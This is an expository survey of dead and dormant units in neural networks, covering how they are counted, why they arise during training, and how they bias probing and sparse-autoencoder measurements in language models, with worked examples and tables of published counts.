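# How dead and dormant units distort interpretability and probing measurements

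## What are dead and dormant units, and how are they counted?

A dead unit is a component of a trained neural network that outputs zero on every example in a given dataset. A dormant unit produces some output, but very little compared with the rest of its layer. Researchers have found such units in image classifiers, agents that learn to play video games, and large language models. They are a practical concern for interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network computes by examining its internal values, because most of the field's methods are statistical. A unit that never varies can bias a statistic, or leave it undefined, without producing an error message.

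### Units, layers and the residual stream

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total, written z. Strictly, a unit is one coordinate of a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) after the activation function, though many papers call it a "neuron". A layer's outputs on a given input are its activations, and a unit fires on an input when its output is not zero.

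Most problems with dead and dormant units come from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an activation function that outputs its input z when z is positive and exactly zero otherwise. Many recent language models use smoother functions. GELU multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and SiLU multiplies z by 1/(1 + e^−z). Both are close to ReLU when z is far from zero.

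Current language models mostly use the transformer architecture. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and feedforward blocks process each token separately. Each block computes a vector and adds it to the stream. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, set out the two common forms of the feedforward block. The older one computes

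h = φ(xW_u), then y = hW_d

where x is the block's input for one token, φ is the activation function, the W's are learned weight matrices, h holds the block's units and y is the vector that goes back into the stream. The newer, gated form computes h by multiplying two vectors entry by entry: xW_u, and a gate φ(xW_g). With ReLU in the gate, a unit outputs zero whenever its gate sum is negative. In the models that Cetin and colleagues trained, the gated version has 5,632 units per block and the residual stream has 2,048 coordinates.

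### Probes, covariances and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on a layer's activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe does well on new inputs, the layer contains information about the property that a weighted sum of its activations can extract.

A covariance matrix has one row and one column for each unit, and each entry records how much two units vary together across inputs. Dividing an entry by the two units' standard deviations gives their correlation. A dead unit has a standard deviation of zero, so its row and column in the covariance matrix are all zeros and its correlations are undefined (zero divided by zero).

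Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of another network. The motivation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions. The encoder maps an activation vector to a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions, one for each nonzero number. The learned directions form a dictionary, and each element of it is called a latent.

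Latents can also be dead, and the terms for them vary between papers, which causes confusion. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) call a latent that never activates a "dead feature", though their list of training settings also uses "unit". In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) call it a "dead neuron". A dead latent belongs to the autoencoder, so the model under study can have no dead units while an autoencoder trained on it has thousands of dead latents, and the reverse can also happen. A reader who sees a percentage of "dead neurons" in an interpretability paper has to check whether it describes the model or the autoencoder.

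### Silent on what?

A ReLU unit fires on inputs for which its weighted sum is above zero, and these inputs fill one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible inputs. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) restricts this region to a bounded range K that real data occupy. If K lies wholly on the negative side of the boundary, the unit never fires on those data, and if K lies wholly on the positive side, it always fires. The same unit can therefore be dead for one K and live for another, so a count of dead units is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

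Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained ReLU image classifiers with six hidden layers of 4,096 units and examined each image class separately. Some units in the last hidden layer were class-selective dead units, meaning they were silent for every training image of some classes and active for others.

For example, suppose a researcher counts dead units over a whole dataset of clothing pictures, and one unit fires for coats but never for sandals. The count correctly lists that unit as live. If the researcher then computes a separate correlation matrix for each class, the unit has no variance in the sandal data, so its correlations there are undefined. The original count doesn't show this because it pools all the classes.

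### The dormancy score

A unit that outputs a tiny amount on a handful of inputs is not dead, yet for many purposes it might as well be. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a definition for such cases that later work builds on. They studied agents that learn from reward, mostly by playing Atari games. The score of unit i is its mean absolute output over the data, divided by the average of that quantity over all H units in the layer:

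s_i = mean|h_i| ÷ [(mean|h_1| + … + mean|h_H|) / H]

A unit is τ-dormant if its score s_i is at or below a chosen threshold τ. The paper describes the scores in a layer as summing to 1, but the formula makes them average 1, so they sum to H. A threshold of 0.1 therefore means a tenth of the layer's average output, however wide the layer is.

In a layer of four units with mean absolute outputs of 4, 3, 0.95 and 0.05, the average is 2, so the scores are 2, 1.5, 0.475 and 0.025. No unit is dormant at τ = 0, one is dormant at τ = 0.025 or τ = 0.1, and two, half the layer, are dormant at τ = 0.5. Sokar and colleagues used 0 to demonstrate the phenomenon, and 0.025 or 0.1 when resetting dormant units during training. Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) used 0.5 in *PRIME*, a method for controllers of drone fleets. The definition does not favour any particular threshold, and dormant shares from papers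 that use different thresholds are not comparable.

Because the score is relative to the layer average, a unit can become dormant without changing. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units with a mean output of 1 each, and one more unit whose mean output grows to 10,000. The layer average is now about 11, so the other 1,000 units score about 0.09 and are all dormant at τ = 0.1. If every unit's output instead shrinks tenfold, the scores stay the same.

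The score also combines how often a unit fires with how strongly it fires. A unit that outputs 20 on one input in 1,000 and zero on the rest has a mean output of 0.02. In a layer whose average is 1, that unit counts as dormant at τ = 0.025, even though it may be the most active unit in the layer on the inputs where it fires.

Absolute thresholds avoid the first of these problems but introduce an arbitrary scale. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses one cut-off, ε, to decide whether a neuron is active on a single example, and another, δ, to decide whether it is dead overall. It also excludes neurons with negligible variance when computing correlations. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and Qiu and colleagues add a measure of the gradient, the signal that drives training, to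 the activation test.

Variance needs a separate test because a coordinate can have a large mean but vary little across inputs. Such a coordinate is called a near-constant dimension. Simon and colleagues describe an idealised case in which one coordinate is near 1,000 on every input while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. That coordinate would rank as by far the most active in the layer by dormancy score, yet its value gives almost no information about the input.

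They use the offset, γ, to measure how far such coordinates dominate a layer. It is the length of the mean activation vector divided by the square root of the total variance. If the layer in their example had 1,024 coordinates, γ would be about 1,000/32, or 31. In real models, after rescaling each token's vector to a standard size, they found that γ was below 1 for a middle layer of the language model GPT-2 and about 15 for the protein-structure model AlphaFold3.

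### When there are no exact zeros

With ReLU, a unit either outputs zero on a given input or it doesn't, but with the smoother functions, whether a unit counts as off is a matter of judgment. The table gives the output of four activation functions for negative sums. Leaky ReLU is a variant of ReLU with a slight slope below zero, here 0.01.

| Function | z = −1 | z = −3 | z = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
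| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.1 |
| GELU | −0.159 | −0.004 | about −8 × 10⁻²³ |
| SiLU | −0.269 | −0.142 | −0.0005 |

Mathematically, the last three functions reach zero only at z = 0, though a computer may round an extremely small output to zero. Cetin and colleagues counted the non-zero units in two language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters. On a given token, an average of 911 of the 5,632 units in a feedforward block were non-zero in the ReLU model, compared with all 5,632 in the SiLU model.

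An exact-zero rule would count no units in the SiLU model as dead, whether or not those units are useful. A researcher who wants a count has to choose a threshold, and the count depends on that choice.

Whether leaky ReLU appears to revive units can depend on the counting rule. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), a study of units that respond to particular classes, replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU and reported that every dead unit recovered. Sokar and colleagues made the same replacement in their game-playing agents, counted with a threshold, and saw only a slight fall in dormant units. The networks and tasks also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the counting rule, but the rule alone could explain the different results. A unit whose sum always stays near −3 outputs about −0.03 under leaky ReLU. This makes it live under the exact-zero rule, but it is still dormant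 at τ = 0.1 if the layer's average output is 1.

Activation sparsity, the share of zero outputs over all units and all inputs, is a different quantity again. If 100 units each fire on a different 1% of the inputs, 99% of the outputs are zero on any one input, but no unit is dead. Cetin and colleagues trained two sparse models that each averaged 29 non-zero units per token. In the first, more than 30% of units were dead by their count. In the second, they repeatedly added noise to the weights of silent units during training, and almost no units were dead.

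### How much data is enough?

If a unit fires independently with probability p on each example, the chance that it stays silent on all N examples is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. So a unit that is silent on N independent examples has, with 95% confidence, a firing rate below about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100,000 examples the bound is 3 in 100,000, and for 20 million it is 1.5 in 10 million.

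The bound never reaches zero. If a language model then processes a billion tokens, a unit counted as dead after 100,000 examples could still fire up to 30,000 times, and one counted as dead after 20 million could fire up to 150 times. Testing more examples can only lower the count of dead units, since a unit that has fired once is no longer counted as dead.

The windows that researchers use vary widely in size. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, used the largest of those below, for the OPT family of language models.

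| Study | What it counts | Counting window (N) | Bound (3/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokar and colleagues | units, at τ = 0 | 64 or 256 examples | 5 in 100, or 1 in 100 |
| Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto | units, within one class | 500 to 6,000 images | 6 in 1,000 to 5 in 10,000 |
| Simon and colleagues | latents, after training | 100,000 examples | 3 in 100,000 |
| Cetin and colleagues | feedforward units | 1 training step, about 1 million tokens | 3 in a million |
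| Voita and colleagues | feedforward units | over 20 million tokens | 1.5 in 10 million |

The longest window is about 300,000 times as long as the shortest. A unit that fires on one token in a million has a 90% chance of looking dead over 100,000 tokens, about a 35% chance over one training step of the size Cetin and colleagues used, and almost no chance over 20 million tokens. Window length alone could explain part of the disagreement between published counts.

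Short windows are used partly because the weights change at every training step, so a long window would mix the behaviour of many slightly different networks. Cetin and colleagues accordingly call a unit dead only "for that step". Sokar and colleagues checked batches of 32, 64, 256 and 1,024 examples and found roughly the same percentage of dormant units each time. This supports short windows for their purpose, but they ran the check at τ = 0.1, where the score depends on an average, so it does not show that an exact-zero count would be equally stable.

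Simon and colleagues also tested their window and found that the share of dead latents levels off at around 100,000 examples across language, vision and biological models. During training they used a longer window of 256,000 examples. Their result supports 100,000 as a working figure for latents, but it is weaker evidence for the units of a language model. Voita and colleagues found neurons in language models that respond to variants of a single word, such as "weather", and a similar neuron for a rare word could easily go millions of tokens without firing.

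The 3/N bound also applies to only one unit at a time. In a layer of 5,632 units, some will be silent by chance, so a bound that holds for all of them at once with 95% confidence has to be about 12/N.

A more serious weakness is that the bound assumes independent tokens, and tokens from the same document are not independent. A rare surname may appear forty times in one article and nowhere else. Voita and colleagues found neurons that fire only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text is about, so most of the window is irrelevant for those neurons. A training step in Cetin and colleagues' work contains 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and so only 512 first positions. If firing depends mainly on the sequence, the effective N is closer to 512 than to a million, and the bound rises to about 6 in 1,000 sequences.

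Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto used the network's training images. The count is exact for those images, but the bound may not hold for new ones.

Enlarging a sample doesn't show whether a unit fires on kinds of input that the sample leaves out. Voita and colleagues used an unusually broad sample that included encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems, computer code, court documents, medical abstracts and parliamentary proceedings. They still left open whether their silent neurons could never fire or responded to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

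Qiu and colleagues found that whether a unit counts as dormant can depend on where the inputs come from. Three simulated drones shared one network, and each saw the scene from its own position. In the layers that choose actions, between 5% and 18% of units were dormant on some drones' observations but not on others'. Those layers have only 32 units, so this is about two to six units, but a difference in viewpoint within a single task was enough to produce it.

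### Which layer does the researcher read?

In a plain ReLU network, such as the image classifiers above, each activation a researcher collects from a hidden layer is the output of one unit, so a dead unit appears in the data as a column of zeros. The same is true of a transformer's feedforward units, the vector h, but generally not of the residual stream, where Simon and colleagues and Chaudhry and colleagues trained their autoencoders.

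The block's output is y = hW_d, a sum in which each unit contributes its own row of W_d multiplied by its activation. A unit therefore adds its row to the stream only when it fires, as Voita and colleagues describe.

Suppose a block has three units that write to a stream with two coordinates, and their rows of output weights are (1, 2), (3, −1) and (0.5, 0.5). If the first unit is dead and the other two output 2 and 1, the block writes (6.5, −1.5), so neither coordinate is zero. The dead unit removes one possible direction of change, but the stream still carries the token's starting vector and everything the other blocks have added.

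A block can lose most of its units and still be able to write in every direction of the residual stream. For example, if a block has 5,632 units and writes to 2,048 coordinates, 3,584 units could die and the output rows of the remaining 2,048 could still, in principle, span the stream.

A residual coordinate is also not a unit in the sense defined earlier, since no activation function acts on it separately. ReLU acts on each feedforward unit separately, which gives the individual coordinates of h a special status. Voita and colleagues cite this as a reason to expect meaningful features in single feedforward neurons more than in single residual coordinates.

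The inputs to a residual stream probe will therefore not normally include columns of zeros, even in a model with many dead feedforward units. They may well include near-constant dimensions. A search for zeros would miss these, so the mean and variance of each coordinate need checking too.

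## Why do units stop firing?

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes as that weight changes. For a unit that outputs h = φ(z), the gradient for the weight on input j is

∂L/∂w_j = ∂L/∂h × φ′(z) × x_j

where L is the error on one example, x_j is the input and φ′(z) is the slope of the activation function at z. ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. If z is negative on every example, all of the unit's gradients are zero, including the one for its bias. Training can therefore switch a ReLU unit off, but it can't switch the unit back on by adjusting that unit's own weights.

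### A boundary that is easier to cross one way

Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, describe unit death as movement across a boundary between weights that let a unit fire and weights that keep it silent. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, so a live unit's weights jitter. Sometimes the jitter carries them across the boundary, where the unit's gradients vanish and the jitter stops. They tested this on small networks with 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Training on only the random part of the usual gradient killed about as many units as ordinary training. Training on Gaussian noise instead, which also moves the weights of dead units, left far fewer units dead.

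In one experiment with a ResNet-18 image classifier, the number of inactive units jumped early in training, and few of those units recovered. A unit counted as inactive if its output stayed below 0.01 in absolute value on every training image. By that rule, inactive units also built up under leaky ReLU, but they are probably not trapped the way dead ReLU units are. With the experiment's negative slope of 0.05, an output that small means the pre-activation z stays between −0.2 and 0.01, so the units' outputs have shrunk towards zero but the units still receive some gradient.

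A dead ReLU unit can start firing again if its inputs shift (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*). In a deep network the inputs often shift because the earlier layers are still training. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, counted the units that fired in a batch of 8,192 tokens as a six-layer language model trained. Each feedforward block had 32,768 units. In the last block, 12.5% of units were silent in the first batch, and nearly all of them were firing by the end of training. In the first block, 3% were silent at the start, and fewer than one in fifty of those started firing. Wild and Anderson suggest that later blocks revive more units because more of the network before them is changing, but add that later blocks may instead benefit more from extra units.

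Weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step, is a less promising way to revive a dead unit. If it shrinks the unit's weights and bias by the same factor, the pre-activation z shrinks by that factor too and stays negative. If it leaves the bias alone, z moves towards the bias, so the unit revives only if the bias is positive.

### Units that start out dead

Some units are silent before training begins. Simon and colleagues used the offset γ to derive the expected number of such latents in a sparse autoencoder. The argument also applies to any ReLU unit with zero bias and random initial weights that are as likely to be negative as positive.

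Let μ be the mean input vector. A unit's input sum splits into two parts:

z = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

In an idealised layer where one input coordinate stays near 1,000, a unit whose weight on that coordinate is −0.01 receives about −10 from it on every input. If the unit's weight vector has length 1, the other coordinates add a fluctuation with a standard deviation of only about 1, so the unit almost never fires.

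In the general case, let w be a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions, and let S be the square root of the inputs' total variance. Across units, w·μ is approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d, where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. For one unit, w·(x − μ) has a standard deviation of about S/√d across inputs.

Now suppose a unit's constant part is −t. The unit fires only on inputs where the varying part exceeds t. If the varying part is normal, the expected number of such inputs among N is N × [1 − Φ(t√d/S)]. Simon and colleagues count the unit as dead when this number falls below one, which happens when t exceeds C × S/√d, with

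C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

The share of units whose constant part lies below −C × S/√d is Φ(−C × S/‖μ‖). Since γ = ‖μ‖/S,

P(dead) = Φ(−C/γ)

For 100,000 inputs, C is about 4.26. The table shows the formula's results at four offsets. By symmetry, the number of units that are always on equals the number that are always off, so the table also shows the share whose state depends on the input.

| Offset γ | C/γ | Off for every input | On for every input | Depends on the input |
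|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.26 | about 0% | about 0% | about 100% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 20% | 20% | 61% |
| 15 | 0.28 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| 27.5 | 0.15 | 44% | 44% | 12% |

The dead share cannot exceed one half, however large γ becomes. At a very large offset, the varying part no longer matters, and the sign of w·μ alone determines whether the unit fires. With random weights, that sign is negative half the time. Units that are always on cause a less noticeable problem, because a ReLU that never switches off passes z through unchanged and adds no nonlinearity. Lyle and colleagues call these "zombie units". Autoencoders that keep only the k largest latents can start with far more than half of all their latents dead, because the latents also compete with one another.

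The predicted share depends only weakly on sample size. Increasing the sample from 1,000 inputs to a million raises C from 3.09 to 4.75, which lowers the share from 27% to 17% at γ = 5.

The formula mainly assumes that the varying part follows a normal distribution across inputs. Simon and colleagues found layers where it doesn't. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest of 100,000 fluctuations was typically 8 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 expected under a normal distribution. Such extremes switch on units that the formula counts as dead. In some layers of ESM3 and a related model, with offsets between about 5 and 15, Simon and colleagues counted 5% to 15% fewer dead latents than predicted. The formula is therefore closer to an upper bound when the data have heavy tails.

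The evidence for it is otherwise good. On artificial data with a controlled offset, the measured shares followed the curve closely. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the share of latents dead in this way was 0.82, with nothing fitted to the data.

Large offsets come from inputs that barely change. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) measured a median γ of 27.54 after untrained image encoders that received screens of the video game Pong, where most of the picture is a bright, static background. An ordinary ReLU layer by itself produces a much smaller offset. If its input sums are standard normal, each output has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58, so γ is about 0.68 and the formula predicts essentially no dead units in the next layer.

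Work on the "dying ReLU" by Lu and others predates this formula and describes units in simple feedforward networks that are dead from the start. *Synaptic Stripping* (2023) cites an asymmetric random initialisation as a way to make such units much rarer. In the transformer that Wild and Anderson trained, about 5% of a layer's units were silent at the start and never became active.

*Aurora* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, reports dead neurons in the early layers of the open language model Rnj-1 and suggests that their number may depend strongly on the scale of the initial weights and on model size. Neither factor appears in the formula, because doubling the weights doubles both parts of z, and d cancels. If the paper is right, scale and size must have their effect during training.

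### Steps that overshoot

In some networks, most dead units stop firing after the first training step. Norton trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 activations, which had an offset of 0.904. Norton raised the offset by moving every activation along the direction of the mean, while keeping the overall size of the activations the same. The next table compares the share of dead units after training with the share the formula gives for the start of training, using the 400,000 tokens on which Norton counted dead units.

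| Offset γ | Formula, at the start | Measured, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 0% | 0.2% |
| 1.8 | 0.6% | 23% |
| 3.6 | 10% | 84% |
| 7.2 | 26% | 99% |

At the two highest offsets, most of the units that ended dead were already dead by step 50 of 20,000. Norton acknowledges a flaw in the design. Holding the overall size fixed shrank the varying part of the activations, which made the autoencoder's sparsity penalty relatively stronger. In repeat runs with a matched penalty and with no penalty, the share of dead units still rose with the offset overall, but not at every level. With no penalty, the share was already high at the unaltered offset, and Norton could not explain why.

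Such early deaths may be caused by the size of the training step. Under Adam, a widely used training algorithm, one step changes each weight by at most about the learning rate, η. If all n weights of a unit change by that much in the direction that lowers z, z falls by η × (|x_1| + … + |x_n|), or roughly ηn when the inputs have magnitudes around 1. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 768 inputs, z falls by about 0.77 in a single step. A unit with a weight vector of length 1 typically starts with a z of about 1, so two or three such steps could stop it from firing.

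A large offset should make this worse. When all inputs share a large mean, one update moves z by nearly the same amount on every input, so a unit can go from firing often to never firing. Norton's results fit this explanation: at a learning rate of 0.003, 41% of units died with GPT-2's own offset, compared with 0.5% after subtracting the mean activation. But Norton did not directly test whether offset and step size compound.

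Several results link high learning rates to dead units. *Synaptic Stripping* calls large updates perhaps the most common cause, and notes that many training schedules use their highest rates early, so units die early and stay dead. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, in a network with one hidden layer of 2k units trained on purely random labels, every hidden unit dies if the learning rate is at least 1, while the units keep responding if it is at most 1/k. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found more dead units at higher learning rates and with smaller batches.

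None of these results tests the specific claim that the harm grows with ηn, but Norton tried to test it. In image classifiers, the learning rate that kept a fixed number of units alive fell as n^−1.16, or as n^−0.92 without the largest layer, close to the predicted n^−1. In sparse autoencoders, the planned test failed because the exponent was 0.67 and Norton had required at least 0.7. A corrected test, designed afterwards, gave 0.97. In game-playing agents, the layer with 3,136 inputs lost a larger share of its units than the layer with 64, but a rival explanation also predicts this.

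The argument also depends on the weight changes lining up with the inputs. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) measured this alignment in language models and found that the standard assumption about it holds only very early in training. Step size could therefore explain deaths in the first steps, but is unlikely to explain later ones.

Units can also die later in training. In the transformer that Wild and Anderson studied, few units switched off in the first 8,000 steps, although the learning rate peaked at step 5,000. The number then rose sharply. They conclude from this timing that the deaths are not accidents caused by an unlucky batch pushing units over the boundary. The argument is weaker than it looks, because if the learning rate decayed over the full million steps of training, it was still within 1% of its peak at step 50,000. The rate would therefore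 have been high throughout the period when units were switching off.

The difference between layers is harder to explain. Every feedforward unit in a standard transformer has the same number of inputs, yet 84% of the units in the first block switched off, compared with only 4% in the last. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 cut the share of units in use from 37% to 13% in the first block but increased it from 56% to 71% in the third.

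Simon and colleagues also name high learning rates as a cause, but they describe the supporting experiment inconsistently. In the text, they report that the learning rate alone produced over 90% dead latents, whether or not they centred the inputs. In the caption for the same experiment, they report less than 6% at every learning rate after centring.

Step size has the weakest support of the explanations for why units die during training. A high learning rate often kills units, but the evidence that it kills them in proportion to the number of inputs comes from one researcher's small networks, and the only test with a pass mark set in advance failed.

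### Drift towards negative weights

*Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) gives the rival explanation. Before training, a network's outputs are random and unrelated to the targets. Shrinking any active unit's output reduces this randomness, which lowers the error on average. The paper proves that for ReLU networks with standard losses, the expected gradient of the loss with respect to a positive input sum z is positive at the start of training. The weights into a unit multiply the outputs of the previous ReLU layer, which are never negative, so their gradients are also positive on average. Training therefore lowers those weights, z falls, and more units stop firing.

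A unit can stop firing without any single large update, because its input sum can drift below zero gradually during training. Shvetsov and colleagues found that a higher learning rate and momentum (carrying part of each update over to the next) both speed up this drift. It appeared even when they trained on random numbers, but not in the first layer, whose inputs had not passed through an activation function. Batch normalisation, which centres each unit's input sum, disrupted the drift. In most of the other networks they tested, between 60% and 80% of input sums ended up negative.

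The proof covers only the start of training, and the measurements are of activation sparsity rather than dead units. The drift of units towards the boundary is well established, but how many it carries across is still unknown.

### Penalties on activity

Researchers sometimes add a penalty to the training loss to make activations sparse. The usual L1 penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute outputs. It adds λ to the loss gradient with respect to an active unit's output h, whether h is 0.1 or 10, so training keeps lowering h unless that would increase the error by more than it reduces the penalty. Once the unit's pre-activation z is negative on every example, neither the penalty nor the error changes its weights.

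This cause of death during training has the strongest evidence, because several groups varied the penalty directly and saw the number of dead units change. Cetin and colleagues found that the share of dead units in their language models rose steadily as they raised the penalty above their recommended level. Most of the change came within about 1,000 steps, or a billion tokens. Simon and colleagues started a ReLU autoencoder with no dead latents, and the strongest penalty they tried killed about 80% of its latents.

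Penalties on the weights have a similar effect, but less directly. They pull z towards zero from above, and the random jitter of training can then push it below zero. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found more dead units in their ResNet-18 as they strengthened either of two common weight penalties. Adding noise to the weights of live units increased the number further.

### New targets and old averages

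A change in the data or the targets can also make units stop firing. Lyle and colleagues trained a small network until it memorised random labels for digit images, then reshuffled the labels and kept training. The number of dead units jumped immediately. The network was confident in answers that were now wrong, and the quickest way to reduce the error was to make it less confident about everything. Early updates therefore tended to move a first-layer unit's input sum in the same direction on all training images, and the gradients were large. As the updates became more varied, some dead units recovered.

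The experiment shows a clear sequence of events, but only in one small network and with an unusually abrupt change. The same group found that changing 1% of the labels at a time did little harm to a network's ability to keep learning, though they were measuring learning there, not the number of dead units.

Adam has a related weakness. It divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. When a unit has been silent for a long time, both averages are close to zero. With Adam's usual settings, the next gradient g gives averages of 0.1g and 0.001g², so the step is 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2 times the learning rate. If no further gradient arrives, the leftover average keeps moving the weights, bringing the total to about 32 times the learning rate. A unit that fires once after a long silence can therefore be pushed back into silence. Simon and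 colleagues mention this failure, which earlier work had identified, but did not test it.

### Silence for some classes only

In classifiers, successful training can make a unit stop firing for some classes. Late in training, the activations for each class tend to cluster around that class's mean, a pattern known as neural collapse. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) proves that in two-layer networks, under strict conditions on the data, the class means also become orthogonal (the dot product of any two is zero).

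ReLU units must specialise if the mean activation vectors of different classes are exactly orthogonal. Let a and b be the mean vectors of two classes. ReLU outputs are never negative, so every term in the dot product a_1b_1 + … + a_Hb_H is zero or more, and the sum is zero only if every term is zero. Each unit must therefore have a mean of zero for at least one of the two classes, which means it outputs zero on every example of that class. With ten classes, each unit is silent for at least nine.

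Real networks only approach this limit. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto found a late surge of class-selective dead units in deeper classifiers, but far fewer of these units than exact orthogonality would produce. The argument offers a plausible reason for the surge, but no one has yet shown that it is the actual reason. These units still receive gradients from the classes on which they fire, so they are not caught in the zero-gradient trap.

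## How common are inactive units in the models people study?

Published counts of inactive feedforward units in language models range from none to 87% of a layer. The number depends on the activation function, the depth of the layer, penalties on activity during training, and the counting rules, which differ between studies. Image classifiers, game-playing agents and sparse autoencoders also have inactive units or latents, but the counts in this survey are for language models.

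### The OPT models

Voita and colleagues made an early count of inactive units that later studies use as a starting point. They examined Meta's open OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and use plain ReLU in their feedforward blocks. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of units never fired on a sample of over 20 million tokens. In the second half of the network, practically every unit fired at least once.

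Larger OPT models had a larger share of dead units, and their live units fired less often. Voita and colleagues attribute both results to the kinds of patterns each layer detects. Early layers mostly detect single words and short phrases, which are limited in number, so a model with enough units can dedicate a unit to one of them. In the largest model, they found 5,351 units that fire almost exclusively for a small group of tokens, such as "title" and "titles". Later layers detect finer differences in meaning, which far outnumber the units, so the model can dedicate few units to single concepts.

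The OPT model with 350 million parameters had no dead units. It applies layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, after its attention and feedforward blocks, while the other OPT models apply it before them. Voita and colleagues think this difference is responsible. They may be right, but the feedforward block receives a normalised vector in both designs, so normalised input alone can't explain the result. A single exception is also weak evidence for any particular cause.

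### Dead or only rare?

Voita and colleagues could not tell whether their silent units were dead or just rarely active. They argue that the difference doesn't matter for their explanation, since a unit that responds only to a very rare pattern is also a reserved unit. That is true of rarely active units, but a unit that no input can activate isn't reserved for anything, so the distinction matters more than they allow.

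Later counts suggest that many silent units in early layers are dead rather than rarely active. Wild and Anderson counted the units of their six-layer transformer that fired at least once in a sequence of 512 tokens, and then in a batch of 8,192. The share rose only from 12.2% to 13.3% in the first block, but from 50.7% to 86.1% in the fifth. If the silent units in the first block were mostly detectors for moderately rare words, 16 times as much text should have activated more of them. The batch is still small, though, and by the rule of three, a unit silent on 8,192 independent tokens could fire as often as once in 2,700.

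*Aurora* counted the dead units among Rnj-1's 524,288 feedforward units and found them concentrated in the early layers. In every layer beyond layer ten, fewer than 0.1% of units were dead. Of the dead units, 99.7% were dead on all four datasets tested, which covered ordinary text, mathematics and code. A unit that fired only on code or mathematics would have been live on at least one of them.

The rule behind that count considers the size of a unit's activations and its leverage, a measure of how much one row contributes to a matrix. It doesn't require activations to be exactly zero, so some of the units may produce a little output. It would also count units as dead if they respond only to patterns that are rare in all four datasets.

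### Many zeros, few dead units

High activation sparsity often gets mistaken for a high rate of unit death. The relation between them is simple. If D is the share of dead units and f is how often the average live unit fires, then

share of non-zero outputs = (1 − D) × f

Two layers can therefore have the same share of zeros even if one has many dead units and live units that fire often, while the other has no dead units and live units that seldom fire. Wild and Anderson measured both cases in one network. The last column of the table divides the share of units that fire on an average token by the share that fire anywhere in the batch.

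| Block | Zeros on an average token | Units silent on all 8,192 tokens | How often a live unit fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.9% | 86.7% | 31% of tokens |
| 2 | 93.2% | 20.7% | 9% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 29.0% | 10% |
| 4 | 93.6% | 27.0% | 9% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 13.9% | 3% |
| 6 | 97.0% | 4.4% | 3% |

In the first block, 86.7% of units are silent, compared with only 4.4% in the last block, even though the last block has slightly more zeros. The percentage of zeros alone doesn't show this difference.

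The table also conflicts with part of the OPT study. Voita and colleagues found that live units fired most rarely in the layers with the most dead units. In the smaller network, live units fire most often, by far, in the block with the most dead units. In both studies, dead units are concentrated early in the network, but the idea that early layers consist of narrow word detectors does not fit the smaller network. Wild and Anderson think its first block instead spreads information across a small set of shared units.

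Better initial weights could recover only a small part of the 86.7% of units that were inactive in the first block, because only about 3% of the block's units were silent from the start and stayed silent. Wild and Anderson give a figure of about 5% for a layer, but it ranges from 0.3% in the last block to 6.7% in the fourth.

Making a model narrower does not seem to eliminate its silent units. Wild and Anderson trained a model, counted the units each block ended up using, and then trained a new model that gave each block only that many. The first block used 7,455 of its 32,768 units (22.7%) in the original model and 1,364 of its 7,455 units (18.2%) in the new one. The other blocks also used about the same fraction as before, and the narrower model performed substantially worse.

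That experiment also suggests that a single count is only a rough guide. The paper describes the first of the experiment's two models as trained in its standard setting, like the model in the table, but one of them used 22.7% of its first block and the other used 13.3%.

### Squared ReLU

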